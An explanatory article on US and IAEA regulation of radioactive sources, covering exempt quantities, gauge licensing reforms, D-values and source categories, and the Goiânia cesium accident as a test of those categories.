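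The reduction for iridium-192 may be a mistake. The NRC's strictest annual limit on intake for it is 200 microcuries. A tenth of that, rounded to the nearest power of ten, is 10 microcuries, which is the present exempt limit, but Appendix C lists 1. The neighboring entry, for a form of iridium with a half-life of 1.4 minutes, is 10, although most radionuclides that decay so quickly are listed at 1,000. Perhaps someone confused the two entries. A limit that is mistakenly low does little harm when it only adds labels to a few containers, but under the new rule it could require someone to get a license.

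Labels and licenses serve different purposes. An unlabeled vial in a licensed laboratory is still covered by the laboratory's license, with trained staff and inspections, whereas an exempt vial may have no such protection. Because of the direct reference, if the NRC later changed a figure in Appendix C because labels had become a nuisance, it would also change who needs a license. The limit on bundling would presumably move too, so a user could combine ten of today's exempt manganese-54 sources in one device.

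Lower limits leave some existing owners with more than the exempt quantity. A person who lawfully bought 10 microcuries of cadmium-109 would have ten times the new limit. In 1970 the Commission protected people who had acquired material under the earlier general license, and the same solution would work here.

### Comments and the Agreement States

The NRC published the change as a direct final rule, a procedure for changes an agency expects to be uncontroversial. The rule takes effect on a set date unless the agency receives a significant adverse comment, which the NRC generally defines as one that challenges the rule's premise or shows that the rule would not work without a change. If such a comment arrives, the agency withdraws the direct final rule and continues with the proposed rule it published at the same time.

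Comments are due by 4 November 2026. As of 7 October, the rule has neither taken effect nor been withdrawn, so Schedule B still applies.

The same rule would exempt some off-site training by Energy Department contractors, such as radiation exercises for police and first responders. The National Law Review says it is unclear how anyone would check that contractors meet the conditions for the exemption, since they would no longer have to request one. An objection to the training exemption could complicate the change to the table.

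A recent example suggests that one objection need not stop a whole direct final rule. In December 2025 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2025) used the same procedure to add expiry dates to some of its regulations. It received one adverse comment, about its reactor rules, but confirmed the rule on 8 January 2026, the date it had originally set.

Even if the October rule takes effect, it will not immediately change the law for most holders. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Exemptions in Agreement States* exempts people in Agreement States from the NRC's own licensing requirements for these materials, with federal agencies as the main exception. Each of these states must therefore amend its own table or announce that it will not enforce the old one.

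Illinois, for example, has its own exempt-quantity table. The version published by the Illinois General Assembly allows 10 microcuries of cobalt-58, the same as Schedule B, while Appendix C allows 100. Once the federal rule is in force, a laboratory in St. Louis could hold 50 microcuries of cobalt-58 without a license, because the NRC regulates Missouri directly. A private laboratory in Illinois would still need a license, though a federal hospital there would not. A company that ships exempt quantities nationwide would have to check which table applies to each customer.

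## Industrial gauges: general and specific licenses

Radiation can be used to measure the thickness of a moving sheet in a steel mill or the level of acid in a chemical plant's tank. A sealed source sits on one side and a detector on the other, and the more material between them, the fewer gamma rays get through. If h is the thickness that stops half the rays, a thickness x lets through a fraction (1/2)^(x/h) of them. For steel and cesium-137, h is about 1.2 centimeters, so an extra millimeter of steel lowers the reading by about 6 percent. The gauge doesn't touch what it measures, so it works where heat or corrosion would ruin other instruments.

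Road crews use a portable version to check that soil or asphalt is dense enough. A worker lowers a rod with a source at its tip into the ground, and detectors in the base count the gamma rays that reach the surface. A typical portable gauge contains 8 millicuries of cesium-137, which is 800 times the exempt quantity. It also contains 40 millicuries of americium-241 mixed with beryllium, which together produce neutrons for measuring moisture.

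A fixed gauge on a large tank may hold far more cesium than that. Yet many fixed gauges need only a general license, while a portable gauge needs a specific one. A fixed gauge stays bolted in place behind its own shielding, and its designers assumed that the people around it would know nothing about radiation. A portable gauge travels by pickup truck, and its safety depends on a worker who moves the source out of its shield and back many times a day. At this level of the system, how predictably a gauge is used can matter more than how much material it holds.

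### A license that comes with the device

Section 31.5 of the NRC's rules grants the general license for gauges. It covers companies, institutions, government agencies, and individuals who use gauges in their business. A paper mill that buys a qualifying gauge becomes a licensee when the gauge arrives, without filing an application or receiving a license document. Its managers may not realize they have a license.

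The rule sets no maximum activity. Instead, it places requirements on the vendor, who must hold a specific license to distribute the device and must first satisfy the NRC or an Agreement State about its design, prototype tests, quality control and labels. Under section 32.51, the vendor must show that people without training in radiation protection can operate the gauge safely and that the source will not come out in ordinary use. The vendor must also show that anyone is unlikely to receive more than 500 millirem a year, which is a tenth of the worker limit and a hundred times the 5 millirem that the Atomic Energy Commission's staff proposed for routine use of smoke detectors. For a fire or an explosion, the corresponding whole-body dose is 15 rem, the same as for a smoke detector.

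In 2009 the NRC proposed adding a cap on activity at a tenth of the IAEA's Category 3 threshold. The commissioners rejected the final version the next year.

The owner of a smoke detector has no duties, but the user of a gauge has several:

- keep the labels on the gauge and follow their instructions
- test for leaks and check the shutter that blocks the beam, usually every six months
- stop using the gauge if the shielding or shutter fails, or if a leak test finds 0.005 microcuries or more
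- leave repairs to the shielding or source to someone with a specific license
- appoint a person who knows the rules and can see that the company follows them

The company may not abandon the gauge. It can transfer the gauge to another general licensee only in limited cases, such as the sale of a factory where the gauge stays in use. Otherwise the gauge must go to someone whose specific license covers it, usually the vendor or a waste company, and the company must report the transfer within 30 days. The company must call the NRC immediately if a missing source could expose the public and its activity is at least 1,000 times the Appendix C quantity, which for cesium-137 means 10 millicuries.

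### Lost gauges and the move to registration

A company can't carry out these duties if nobody there knows about them. A gauge can still be in place after the manager who bought it has left, and in a plant full of pipes it looks like ordinary equipment. In a mid-1980s survey, the NRC found that about 15 percent of the general licensees it sampled could not account for all their devices.

Many lost sources end up in scrap metal. In 1983 a steel mill in Auburn, New York, melted a cobalt-60 source in its scrap, and other mills have since melted cesium and other sources. A source's protective metal housing makes it attractive to scrap dealers and blocks much of its radiation from reaching the detectors at the mill's gate. A melt has often cost the mill around $10 million in cleanup and lost production. Proper disposal might have cost the company that lost the gauge a few thousand dollars, so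 the company had some reason not to search hard for it.

The NRC proposed in 1991 that users should confirm what they had, but put the idea aside for lack of resources. It finally adopted a registration requirement in December 2000. Users must register a device each year, and pay a fee, if its labeled activity reaches these levels:

| Radionuclide | Registration starts at | Exempt quantity today |
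|---|---|---|
| Cesium-137 | 10 millicuries | 10 microcuries |
| Cobalt-60 | 1 millicurie | 1 microcurie |
| Strontium-90 | 0.1 millicuries | 0.1 microcuries |
| Radium-226 | 0.1 millicuries | None |
| Americium-241 and other elements heavier than uranium | 1 millicurie | None |

For the first three, registration starts at exactly 1,000 times the exempt quantity. That is far below the IAEA's D-value, the level at which a source can cause severe injury. For cesium-137, the threshold is 10 millicuries, about 1/270 of the D-value. The NRC was trying to keep sources out of scrapyards and steel mills, where amounts much smaller than the D-value can do expensive damage.

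The annual registration lists each device by model and serial number, and a company representative must certify that someone has physically found the device and read its label. The form shows the regulator where the gauges are and reminds the company that it has them.

The NRC's May 2026 proposal would relax two rules on idle gauges. The limit on keeping a gauge that a company no longer plans to use would rise from two years to three, because getting bids and arranging disposal can take that long. Companies would also have to count standby gauges only twice a year instead of every quarter. The agency notes that most specific licensees count their sources twice a year, and says experience shows that general licensees keep adequate control of their devices.

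The comparison with specific licensees is reasonable, but the claim about experience fits poorly with the 1980s survey. People are also most likely to forget gauges that are idle.

The same proposal would remove an inconsistency between limits that were set separately. Another general license lets laboratories use prepackaged test materials with up to 10 microcuries of carbon-14 per unit, although anyone may own 100 microcuries of carbon-14 without a license. The general-license limits date from 1968, and the NRC now wants to raise the carbon-14 limit to 100 microcuries and the tritium limit from 50 to 1,000 to match the exempt quantities.

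### What a specific license requires

A company that wants a portable gauge has to apply for permission and wait. Under section 30.33, the regulator approves an application if:

- the purpose is one that the Atomic Energy Act allows
- the equipment and facilities are adequate to protect health and property
- the applicant has the training and experience to use the material safely
- the applicant meets any special rules for that type of use

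To get a specific license for a portable gauge, a company must name a radiation safety officer, show that users will take a safety course, and describe where it will store the gauge and how it will track it, test it and respond to an accident. Thieves often take gauges from parked trucks, so the NRC also requires two independent physical barriers, such as a locked case chained inside a locked vehicle, whenever nobody is watching the gauge.

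Reviewers and applicants go back and forth until they agree on the terms, which then become part of the license. Many later changes, such as a new safety officer, require an amendment.

Inspectors then check whether the company does what it promised. The NRC has traditionally made its first visit within about a year and then returned at intervals based on risk, from a year or two for industrial radiographers to about five years for gauge users. It is now reviewing those intervals in response to the ADVANCE Act, a 2024 law on nuclear licensing.

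Between inspections, the NRC depends on licensees to report problems. If a gauge's shutter sticks open, for example, the user must notify the NRC within 24 hours and send a written report within 30 days. The NRC has asked for comments on whether it needs these reports when the shutter is normally open and the user finds no hazard. Without them, the user would decide whether there was a hazard, and nobody outside the company would hear about a wrong decision.

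### Larger inventories

A university may have dozens of laboratories that use different radionuclides and change their experiments every few months. Amending its license each time would be impractical, so Part 33 offers broad-scope licenses, under which the institution approves its own users and uses. The more material it may hold, the stronger its internal oversight has to be:

| License | Amount allowed | Who oversees the work |
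|---|---|---|
| Type A | Whatever the license specifies, often many curies | A radiation safety committee, including management and experienced users, plus a radiation safety officer |
| Type B | Up to a listed limit for each radionuclide, such as 100 curies of tritium | A radiation safety officer, who reviews each proposed use |
| Type C | A hundredth of the Type B limit | Users or supervisors with a science or engineering degree, or equivalent training, and 40 hours of radiation training |

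Type B and C licenses use the same sum of fractions as exempt mixtures, but the sum covers everything the institution holds under the license. A Type A applicant must also have experience with radioactive materials, since its committee will do much of the regulator's job.

The amount of material also determines how much money a licensee must guarantee for eventual cleanup. The thresholds are multiples of the values in another table of radionuclides, and any radionuclide not listed there gets a strict default. Germanium-68, which hospitals use to produce gallium-68 for scans, isn't listed, so a hospital with more than 0.1 millicuries in unsealed form must guarantee $225,000, and one with more than 1 millicurie must guarantee $1,125,000. In 2015 the NRC's medical advisers concluded that the cleanup rules were deterring hospitals from using gallium-68 scans.

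The May proposal would raise the germanium thresholds a hundredfold by adopting the figures in Appendix C. It would keep the current figures where Appendix C is stricter, as for cadmium-109, because the NRC sees no safety reason to lower them. But the NRC's October rule on exempt quantities would adopt the stricter figure for cadmium-109, even though some owners would then need a license.

### Forty states and one federal agency

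The NRC has about 2,700 active specific licenses, while 40 Agreement States regulate about 20,000 licensees, or almost nine-tenths of the total. These figures exclude companies that have only a generally licensed gauge.

The NRC must find that a state's program protects the public adequately and is compatible with its own before it hands over authority. It then reviews the program periodically. States have to copy some federal rules almost word for word, such as those that affect products crossing state lines. They can be stricter on other rules as long as they achieve the same essential objective, and they can ignore some.

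Portable gauges test this arrangement because construction crews take them across state lines. A company with an Agreement State license can work under NRC jurisdiction for up to 180 days a year if it files a form and pays a fee. From 2020 to 2024 the NRC handled an average of 180 first filings and 1,386 changes a year, and it approved nearly all of them. It inspects such work about 21 times a year. The form is due three days before the first job, but the May proposal would let a company file it on the day of the job.

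### The standard general license

The main change in the May proposal is a new tier between the two existing licenses. The NRC would call it a "standard general license" and offer it for portable gauges, more types of fixed gauge, and some diagnostic medical uses, analytical instruments and laboratory tests. Companies could still choose a specific license, and would need one for anything unusual.

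At least 30 days before acquiring the material, a company would submit a registration form, certify that it understood the requirements, and pay a fee. The NRC would return a copy of the form with a registration number, which the company could show to a seller as proof that it may receive the gauge. The company would not negotiate terms, because the regulation would contain them. To change its safety officer or add a location, it would notify the NRC 30 days ahead instead of requesting an amendment. According to *Material Changes*, a summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis, the agency has also drafted guidance on how its staff and the states should evaluate registrations.

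The requirements for a portable gauge would be similar to today's. The company would still need a safety officer, trained users, access to a radiation meter, leak tests and an inventory every six months, and the two-barrier rule would still apply. It could list up to five permanent locations, not counting temporary job sites.

The NRC argues that its specific licenses for standard operations are already almost identical apart from the names and addresses, and that most users of portable gauges work under the same conditions. If every applicant makes the same commitments, the agency can write them into a regulation instead of repeating them in each license. In its press release, the NRC promises "faster, simpler licensing for common uses".

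That argument works well for the terms of the license, but less well for the applicant. Two companies can sign identical commitments when only one has a competent safety officer. An individual review is a chance to find this out before the gauge arrives, and to check that the company exists. The number of applications that reviewers had to send back before issuing licenses would be better evidence of what the review achieves, but identical licenses don't show that number.

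The NRC says it would inspect these licensees as it inspects specific licensees doing the same work. But the inspector would often be the first official to look at their training records, so a weak program could run for months or years before anyone noticed. If the agency also inspected less often, a weak program could go unnoticed even longer.

To use the new license, a company would still have to keep its total amount of radioactive material below the Category 2 level, where federal security rules begin, and below the levels that require cleanup funding or an emergency plan. A company could own about 360 typical portable gauges before reaching the Category 2 level. In practice, therefore, whether a company qualifies depends on the type of device, and the limit on amount serves mainly to prevent stockpiling.

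### Estimated savings

The Federal Register notice for the May proposal gives net savings of $2,987,000. Raunikar (2025), in *Regulatory Analysis for the Proposed Rule*, explains that this is an annual figure for the whole package, including cleanup funding, radiography and consumer products:

| Who saves | Estimated annual saving |
|---|---|
| Industry | $1,897,000 |
| Agreement States | $966,000 |
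| NRC | $125,000 |

The same analysis includes a simulation that allows for uncertainty in the inputs. Its average is $1.48 million, with a 95 percent range of $1.31 million to $1.66 million. The headline figure is twice that average, so the simulation's average is safer to quote.

Raunikar estimates that the changes to general licenses would affect 477 NRC licensees and 716 in Agreement States. In its paperwork estimate, the NRC expects about 400 licensees to switch to the new registration form. They would spend about 880 hours a year in total on that form, while time spent on the present application form would fall by about 1,700 hours, a net saving of roughly two hours a year for each licensee. Lower fees and shorter waits may matter more to a small company than this. But the NRC is still asking licensees how many would switch, so all these figures are guesses about demand.

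### The dispute over medical generators

The medical version of the license would cover common diagnostic scans with eight named radionuclides. It would exclude radionuclides used in positron emission tomography (PET), for which the NRC wants to evaluate the facility's design. In June 2026 the NRC's Advisory Committee on the Medical Uses of Isotopes endorsed the proposal in the report *Subcommittee on Modernizing Regulations for Byproduct Material Use Rulemaking*. The committee noted that the training requirements would stay in line with current ones, and that inspectors, rather than license reviewers, would check the documents.

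The committee's Agreement State member dissented because the license would also cover technetium generators. These contain molybdenum-99, which decays into the technetium-99m that hospitals use for scans. Staff wash the technetium out with saline as they need it. The member said that workers who do this routinely receive high doses to their hands, and that spills have badly contaminated people and buildings. A generator involves curies of unsealed liquid, while the material in a gauge stays in its capsule. The member wanted regulators to keep vetting the facility and its procedures before any material arrives.

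The dissent has the stronger argument. The NRC excludes PET because the facility matters, which is also true of generators. The limits on amount would help little, because molybdenum-99 isn't on the Category 2 list and decays too quickly to count toward cleanup funding. If, according to the dissent, few diagnostic licensees use generators, then leaving generators out would take very little away from the program.

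The American College of Radiology (ACR) generally supports a lighter burden on medical licensees but wants the new option limited to facilities that meet the current training criteria for the physicians in charge. It also noted that the NRC had not yet published a separate proposal on medical licensing, which made it hard to judge how the two would fit together. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance listed 14 July as the publication date for that proposal.

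States would not have to offer the standard general license, but they would have to recognize one issued by the NRC or another state when its holder came to work temporarily. A state that reviewed each of its own gauge users could therefore have visiting crews on its roads whom no regulator had reviewed individually. The final rule is due in March 2027. Until then, a company that wants a portable gauge must still apply for a specific license.

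## The IAEA's five categories and how they are calculated

The NRC's proposed license for portable gauges would apply only below Category 2, a level the NRC took from the IAEA. Exempt quantities are based on doses regulators consider small enough to accept, whereas the IAEA's categories are based on doses that kill or permanently injure people. The agency works back from those doses to the amount of material that could deliver them if nobody controlled it.

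### From injury to activity

That amount is the D-value. The IAEA gives it in terabecquerels (TBq). One TBq is a trillion becquerels, or about 27 curies. *Dangerous quantities of radioactive material (D-values)* (2006) explains the calculation, which begins with scenarios in which people could be exposed to a source that is no longer under control. In one, someone finds a small metal capsule and carries it in a pocket. In another, an unshielded source lies for days or weeks in a room where people live or work. In others, a fire or a bomb turns the material into dust that people inhale, a leaking capsule contaminates someone's hands, or someone puts the material in a public water supply.

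The next step is to decide what counts as a severe injury. The IAEA includes any injury that kills, threatens life or permanently reduces the quality of life. Reddened skin doesn't qualify, but a hand that no longer works properly does, and so does thyroid damage that leaves a person dependent on hormone drugs. For each type of injury the agency chose a reference dose:

| Tissue and exposure | Reference dose |
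|---|---|
| Bone marrow, from a source in the room | 1 gray in 100 hours |
| Soft tissue, from a source in the pocket or hand | 25 gray |
| Lungs, from inhaled long-lived alpha emitters | 25 gray in a year |
| Thyroid, from inhaled or swallowed iodine | 5 gray |

The lung figure comes from animal studies, which suggest that about 5 percent of people who received that dose would develop radiation pneumonitis, a potentially fatal inflammation.

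The agency then calculates how much activity would deliver the reference dose. A rough calculation for cobalt-60 in a room matches the IAEA's figure of 0.03 TBq. At one meter, a one-curie source gives about 0.013 gray an hour, or 1.3 gray in 100 hours. A source that gives 1 gray in that time therefore has about 0.77 curies, or 0.028 TBq. Cesium-137 gives about a quarter of the dose per curie, so the same calculation gives about 0.1 TBq.

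Finally, the IAEA compares the result for an intact source with the result for dispersed material and takes the lower one.

| Radionuclide | Intact source (TBq) | Dispersed material (TBq) | D-value (TBq) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cobalt-60 | 0.03 | 30 | 0.03 |
| Cesium-137 | 0.1 | 20 | 0.1 |
| Americium-241 | 8 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Polonium-210 | 8,000 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Tritium | No limit | 2,000 | 2,000 |

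The D-value for the gamma emitters cobalt-60 and cesium-137 is based on exposure to an intact source, while the value for americium-241 is based on exposure to dust. For a few radionuclides, the limit is not based on dose. Uranium-235's D-value corresponds to about a kilogram because enough of it in one place can start a chain reaction, while natural uranium has no limit.

The americium figure depends heavily on how the dust spreads. To give a pair of lungs weighing about a kilogram a dose of 25 gray in a year, roughly 900,000 becquerels of americium would have to stay in them the whole time, which is the amount in about 24 smoke detectors. The D-value is more than 60,000 times higher because only a tiny fraction of a burned or exploded source would end up in any one person's lungs. If the true fraction were ten times larger than assumed, the D-value would be ten times too high.

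The IAEA chose realistic assumptions over very cautious ones, arguing that overly conservative values would waste resources and give the public an unrealistic idea of the risk. For example, a dose of 0.1 gray between the 8th and 25th weeks of pregnancy can measurably lower a child's intelligence, but the agency did not count this injury because an accident would rarely involve a woman at that stage. Counting it would have cut the figures for intact sources by about a factor of ten.

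The first D-values relied on expert judgment about dangerous doses. The IAEA later recalculated them with a statistical model of the dose that would injure 5 percent of the people exposed, and the results agreed well enough that it kept the original values. Because the two methods shared most of their scenarios, this agreement supports the reference doses more than the scenarios.

### The A/D ratio and its boundaries

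Dividing a source's activity, A, by the D-value of its radionuclide gives the A/D ratio. A ratio of 1 means that the source has just enough activity to count as dangerous. The ratio puts very different materials on one scale, so 0.3 TBq of cobalt-60 and 1 TBq of cesium-137 both have a ratio of 10. The IAEA's *Categorization of Radioactive Sources*, a safety guide published in 2005 as RS-G-1.9, divides the scale into five categories:

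| Category | A/D ratio | What the unshielded source could do | Typical sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 or more | Probably kill someone who stays close for a few minutes to an hour | Irradiators for food or blood; machines that treat cancer with a gamma-ray beam |
| 2 | 10 to 1,000 | Possibly kill someone who stays close for hours to days | Industrial radiography, which takes gamma-ray images of welds |
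| 3 | 1 to 10 | Permanently injure someone who handles it for some hours | Large fixed gauges; probes that measure the rock around an oil well |
| 4 | 0.01 to 1 | Temporarily injure someone, though this is unlikely | Portable gauges; bone-density scanners |
| 5 | Below 0.01, down to the exemption level | No permanent injury | Instruments that identify metals; small permanent implants for cancer |

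The hospital blood irradiator with 3,000 curies of cesium-137 has about 111 TBq, so its ratio is 1,110, and it belongs in Category 1.

Only the boundary at 1 follows directly from the D-value. The IAEA added one at 10 because a source with ten times the D-value could give a life-threatening dose in a fairly short time. That left some very large sources in the same category as much smaller ones used in hospitals, so the agency added another boundary at 1,000, guided by operating experience, past accidents and professional judgment. It set the boundary at 0.01 in the same way. Each D-value is rounded to one significant figure, and the guide advises countries not to subdivide the categories because finer steps would imply more precision than the method has.

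According to the guide, even a Category 1 source would be unlikely to cause permanent injury if a fire or explosion dispersed it. There would be little or no immediate health risk beyond a few hundred meters, but a square kilometer or more might need cleaning up. For a Category 2 source, the area needing cleanup would probably be no more than a square kilometer.

These descriptions fit gamma emitters best. An americium source with a ratio of 10 contains 0.6 TBq, far less than the 8 TBq at which an intact source becomes dangerous. As long as it stayed sealed, sitting near it would be much less risky than the description of Category 2 implies. The IAEA therefore warns readers not to infer a dose from a ratio.

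### Americium from the ceiling to the oil well

A smoke detector with 37,000 becquerels of americium-241 has a ratio of about 0.0000006, and about 1.6 million detectors would equal one D-value. The predecessor of the 2005 guide, the IAEA's *Categorization of radioactive sources* (2003), lists larger americium sources and their typical activities:

| Source | Typical activity | Equivalent in smoke detectors | A/D ratio | Category by ratio |
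|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke detector | 1 microcurie | 1 | 0.0000006 | 5 |
| Radioactive lightning rod | 1.3 millicuries | 1,300 | 0.0008 | 5 |
| Static eliminator in a factory | 30 millicuries | 30,000 | 0.02 | 4 |
| Thickness gauge | 600 millicuries | 600,000 | 0.4 | 4 |
| Calibration source | 10 curies | 10 million | 6 | 3 |
| Oil-well probe | 20 curies | 20 million | 12 | 2 |

Category 1 would require 60 TBq of americium, the amount in 1.6 billion smoke detectors. The largest americium source on the IAEA's list has a ratio of only 14.

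A smoke detector contains almost four times the international exemption level for americium-241, which is 10,000 becquerels. By activity alone it would fall into Category 5, but it is exempt because of its design.

Several small sources can together reach a higher category. When sources are close together, as in a storeroom, a regulator may add their A/D ratios. This is the same sum of fractions that applies to exempt mixtures, with D-values in place of exempt quantities. A typical portable gauge has 40 millicuries of americium-241 and 8 millicuries of cesium-137. For a depot with 37 of these gauges, the calculation is:

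- americium-241: 0.055 TBq ÷ 0.06 TBq = 0.91
- cesium-137: 0.011 TBq ÷ 0.1 TBq = 0.11
- total: 1.02

Neither radionuclide reaches its D-value alone, but together they put the depot in Category 3. Each gauge by itself is in Category 4. The guide lets the regulator decide whether to add sources together. The choice matters because a thief who broke into the depot could take all 37 gauges, while a worker using one on a road would be exposed only to that one.

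### When the use overrides the ratio

The oil-well probe has a ratio of 12, which would put it in Category 2, but the IAEA assigns it to Category 3. For common uses, the agency started with the ratio and also considered how people use a source, whether it moves around, who supervises it and how often similar sources have caused accidents.

| Source | Typical ratio | Category by ratio | Category assigned |
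|---|---|---|---|
| Strontium-90 generator for remote sites | 740 | 2 | 1 |
| Plutonium-238 generator | 170 | 2 | 1 |
| Ytterbium-169 radiography source | 0.6 | 4 | 2 |
| Iridium-192 source for high-dose cancer treatment | 2.8 | 3 | 2 |
| Americium-beryllium oil-well probe | 12 | 2 | 3 |

The generators turn the heat of radioactive decay into electricity, and they often stand unattended in remote places. The IAEA gave them as an example when it explained the boundary at 1,000, which was meant to separate them from hospital sources. But the typical generator still falls below the boundary, so the agency had to use its judgment to move generators into a higher category. The boundary therefore works less well than the explanation suggests, at least for these generators.

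Radiography sources moved up because of their accident record. Crews carry them from job to job and repeatedly wind them out of their shielding. The capsule is also small and easy for someone to pick up. Some large cobalt-60 level gauges moved down because few people can get close to them.

It is less clear why the IAEA moved the oil-well probe down, since the probe travels between sites. The IAEA may have preferred to keep each use in a single category where possible. Probes with cesium-137 typically have a ratio of 0.7, which would put them in Category 4, so Category 3 is a compromise between the cesium and americium probes. Using a single category makes the list simpler, but it also places an americium probe below a radiography source whose ratio is a twentieth as large.

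A category assigned by use also doesn't change as the material decays. The hospital irradiator's ratio would drop below 1,000 after about four and a half years, but the IAEA would still put the irradiator in Category 1. A regulator can depart from the list when it knows more about a particular source. When nobody knows what a source is for, as can happen at a border, the guide suggests using the ratio alone.

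### From three categories to five

The first version of the scheme relied much more on judgment. After a 1998 conference in Dijon on the safety and security of radioactive sources, the IAEA's members asked for a plan to improve control of them, which included ranking the sources. The IAEA's *Categorization of radiation sources* (2000) sorted uses into three categories. Category 1 contained industrial radiography, irradiators and large machines for external cancer treatment. Category 2 contained oil-well probes, larger fixed gauges and sources that doctors place inside patients. Category 3 included smaller fixed gauges.

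The agency said then that activity alone could not show how hazardous a source was. It compared sources by half-life, physical form, portability, accident history and what happened to them after use, but it published no formula for combining these factors. Its review of accidents found that radiography sources caused the most accidents, and that three-quarters of the cases in which people lost control of them happened because operators made mistakes or did not follow procedures. Sources from cancer treatment machines caused a larger share of the deaths because they contained more material and exposed more people.

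The scheme had no formula, so a regulator could only compare an unfamiliar device with those on the list. It also left out unsealed material. The IAEA's governing board asked for a revision in 2001, and the 2003 version introduced the A/D ratio and the five categories. Regulators could then categorize any source whose radionuclide had a D-value, including sources in devices invented later.

The new method changed how sources ranked as well as the number of categories. Industrial radiography dropped to Category 2 from the top category, where it had been placed because of its many accidents. The ratio measures only how severe injuries could be, while the 2000 scheme also included the likelihood of an accident. The agency then used judgment to account for accident history again, as with the ytterbium sources.

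The 2005 safety guide kept the method and gave it a higher status. The 2003 document was a technical report, while a safety guide contains formal recommendations that go through committees of experts from the member states. The guide also lowered the D-value of germanium-68 from 0.7 to 0.07 TBq and changed the description of Category 5 from "not dangerous" to "most unlikely to be dangerous". The new wording is more accurate, since the guide notes that even a Category 5 source can give someone more than the annual dose limit if nobody controls it properly.

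### The Code of Conduct

The categories became politically important through the Code of Conduct on the Safety and Security of Radioactive Sources, which the IAEA published in 2004. The code covers Categories 1 to 3, the sources with a ratio of at least 1, which the IAEA asks governments to regulate from manufacture to disposal.

The Code's most specific recommendations apply to Category 1 and 2 sources. Each country should keep a national register of at least these sources. Before one crosses a border, the exporting country should notify the importing country and, where appropriate, obtain its consent. It should also make sure, as far as it can, that the buyer has permission to own the source and that the buyer's country can regulate it. The Code allows departures in exceptional circumstances.

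The Code is a set of recommendations, not a treaty, so a country can ignore it without breaking international law. Well over a hundred governments have made a political commitment by writing to the IAEA that they intend to follow it. The recommendations become binding when a country writes them into its own law, as the United States did with its security rules for Categories 1 and 2. The European Union's binding *Council Directive 2013/59/Euratom* (2013) lists the activities that define a high-activity sealed source and adopts the IAEA's D-value for any radionuclide not listed.

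Registers and export controls that stop at Category 2 leave out sources that the IAEA itself calls dangerous. The 2005 guide acknowledges this and suggests that regulators consider registering Category 3 sources too, because they can cause severe injuries. The case for stopping at Category 2 is that Category 3 includes many industrial gauges, and a register is useful only if the regulator can keep it up to date.

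### Harms outside the scale

The scale does not account for cancer. The IAEA reasons that injuries would overshadow any rise in cancer soon after an accident, and that sources in higher categories generally carry a higher cancer risk anyway. Both reasons are reasonable for ranking emergencies, but a source in a low category can still pose a substantial risk. For example, a source with 0.01 TBq of cesium-137, a tenth of the D-value, is in Category 4. Someone who worked one meter from it, unshielded, for eight hours a day would receive roughly 200 millisieverts in a month, which under the linear model adds about 1 percentage point to the lifetime risk of fatal cancer.

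The D-values also assume that nobody swallows radioactive material on purpose or feeds it to someone else. In November 2006, the former Russian security officer Alexander Litvinenko died in London after drinking tea that contained polonium-210. Investigators estimated that he had swallowed a few billion becquerels, less than a tenth of the D-value for polonium-210. That amount would fall in Category 4, which the IAEA describes as very unlikely to injure anyone permanently.

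Clean-up costs are a larger omission, because ordinary accidents can cause them. Dispersed cesium-137 is likely to cause severe injuries only from about 20 TBq, or 200 times the D-value, but far smaller amounts can make a building unusable or force a costly clean-up at a steel mill, as lost gauges have done. The 2000 scheme listed contamination among the factors behind its ranking. Later versions excluded economic and social consequences because the IAEA had no accepted way to measure and compare them across countries, and clean-up costs vary by country.

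That decision lets every country use the same numbers, but it hides differences between materials. Many irradiators contain cesium as cesium chloride, a salt that dissolves in water and spreads easily. Cobalt-60 sources are usually solid metal and much easier to recover. A cobalt source and a cesium chloride source with the same ratio get the same category, even though the cesium could contaminate a neighborhood and the cobalt probably could not. Regulators may consider chemical form when they assign a category, but the D-value does not measure the cost of cleaning up a district, or the kind of lost trade and public fear that followed the 1987 accident in Goiânia, Brazil.

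## Goiânia, Seattle and Western Australia: three tests of the categories

Accidents can show whether a source's category predicts the harm it does. Three well-documented accidents involved cesium-137, which has a D-value of 0.1 TBq, so the sources' ratios of activity to D-value are easy to compare.

| Accident | Activity | A/D ratio | Category by ratio | Category by use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goiânia, Brazil, 1987: cancer treatment machine | 50.9 TBq | 509 | 2 | 1 |
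| Seattle, 2019: research irradiator | About 107 TBq | 1,073 | 1 | 1 |
| Western Australia, 2023: mining gauge | 0.019 TBq | 0.19 | 4 | 4 |

The Seattle source had twice the ratio of the one in Goiânia. Yet four people died in Goiânia and nobody died in Seattle.

### Goiânia: an abandoned source

The IAEA's *The Radiological Accident in Goiania* (1988) describes how a private clinic moved to new premises around the end of 1985 and left behind a machine that treated cancer with gamma rays. The clinic's license required it to tell Brazil's nuclear regulator, but it didn't. In September 1987, two men who hoped to sell the machine for scrap removed the part that held the radioactive source and took it home in a wheelbarrow. Both soon began vomiting and blamed something they had eaten.

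One of them punctured the steel capsule with a screwdriver. A junkyard owner bought the pieces on 18 September and noticed the material glowing blue that night. He invited neighbors and relatives to see it and gave away fragments the size of rice grains. Some people rubbed the powder on their skin like carnival glitter.

Doctors diagnosed allergies and tropical diseases. On 28 September the junkyard owner's wife, convinced the powder was killing her family, took what was left of the source by bus to a public health office. A physicist visiting the city measured the radiation the next morning, just in time to dissuade the fire brigade from throwing the source into a river.

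The wife, her six-year-old niece and two junkyard workers died. Another 28 people had radiation burns. The authorities checked about 112,000 people and found 249 with contamination on or in their bodies. Crews demolished seven houses and removed 3,500 cubic meters of waste.

The source belonged in Category 2 by its ratio, even in 1971, when it was new and contained 74 TBq. The IAEA's present guide puts cancer treatment machines in Category 1 because of their use. That higher category doesn't quite count as a successful prediction, because the categories came later and the agency considered past accidents when it assigned uses to them. Goiânia is therefore a fairer test of the ratio than of the category based on use.

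The ratio predicted the danger to someone close by reasonably well. At one meter, the unshielded source gave about 4.6 gray an hour, so an hour at that distance could be fatal. An hour is at the upper end of the "few minutes to an hour" in the description of Category 1, while the description of Category 2 gives hours to days. A source exactly on the boundary between the two, at a ratio of 1,000, would have taken about half an hour to give the same dose. The hazard doesn't change suddenly at that boundary, so a regulator shouldn't make too much of which side a source falls on.

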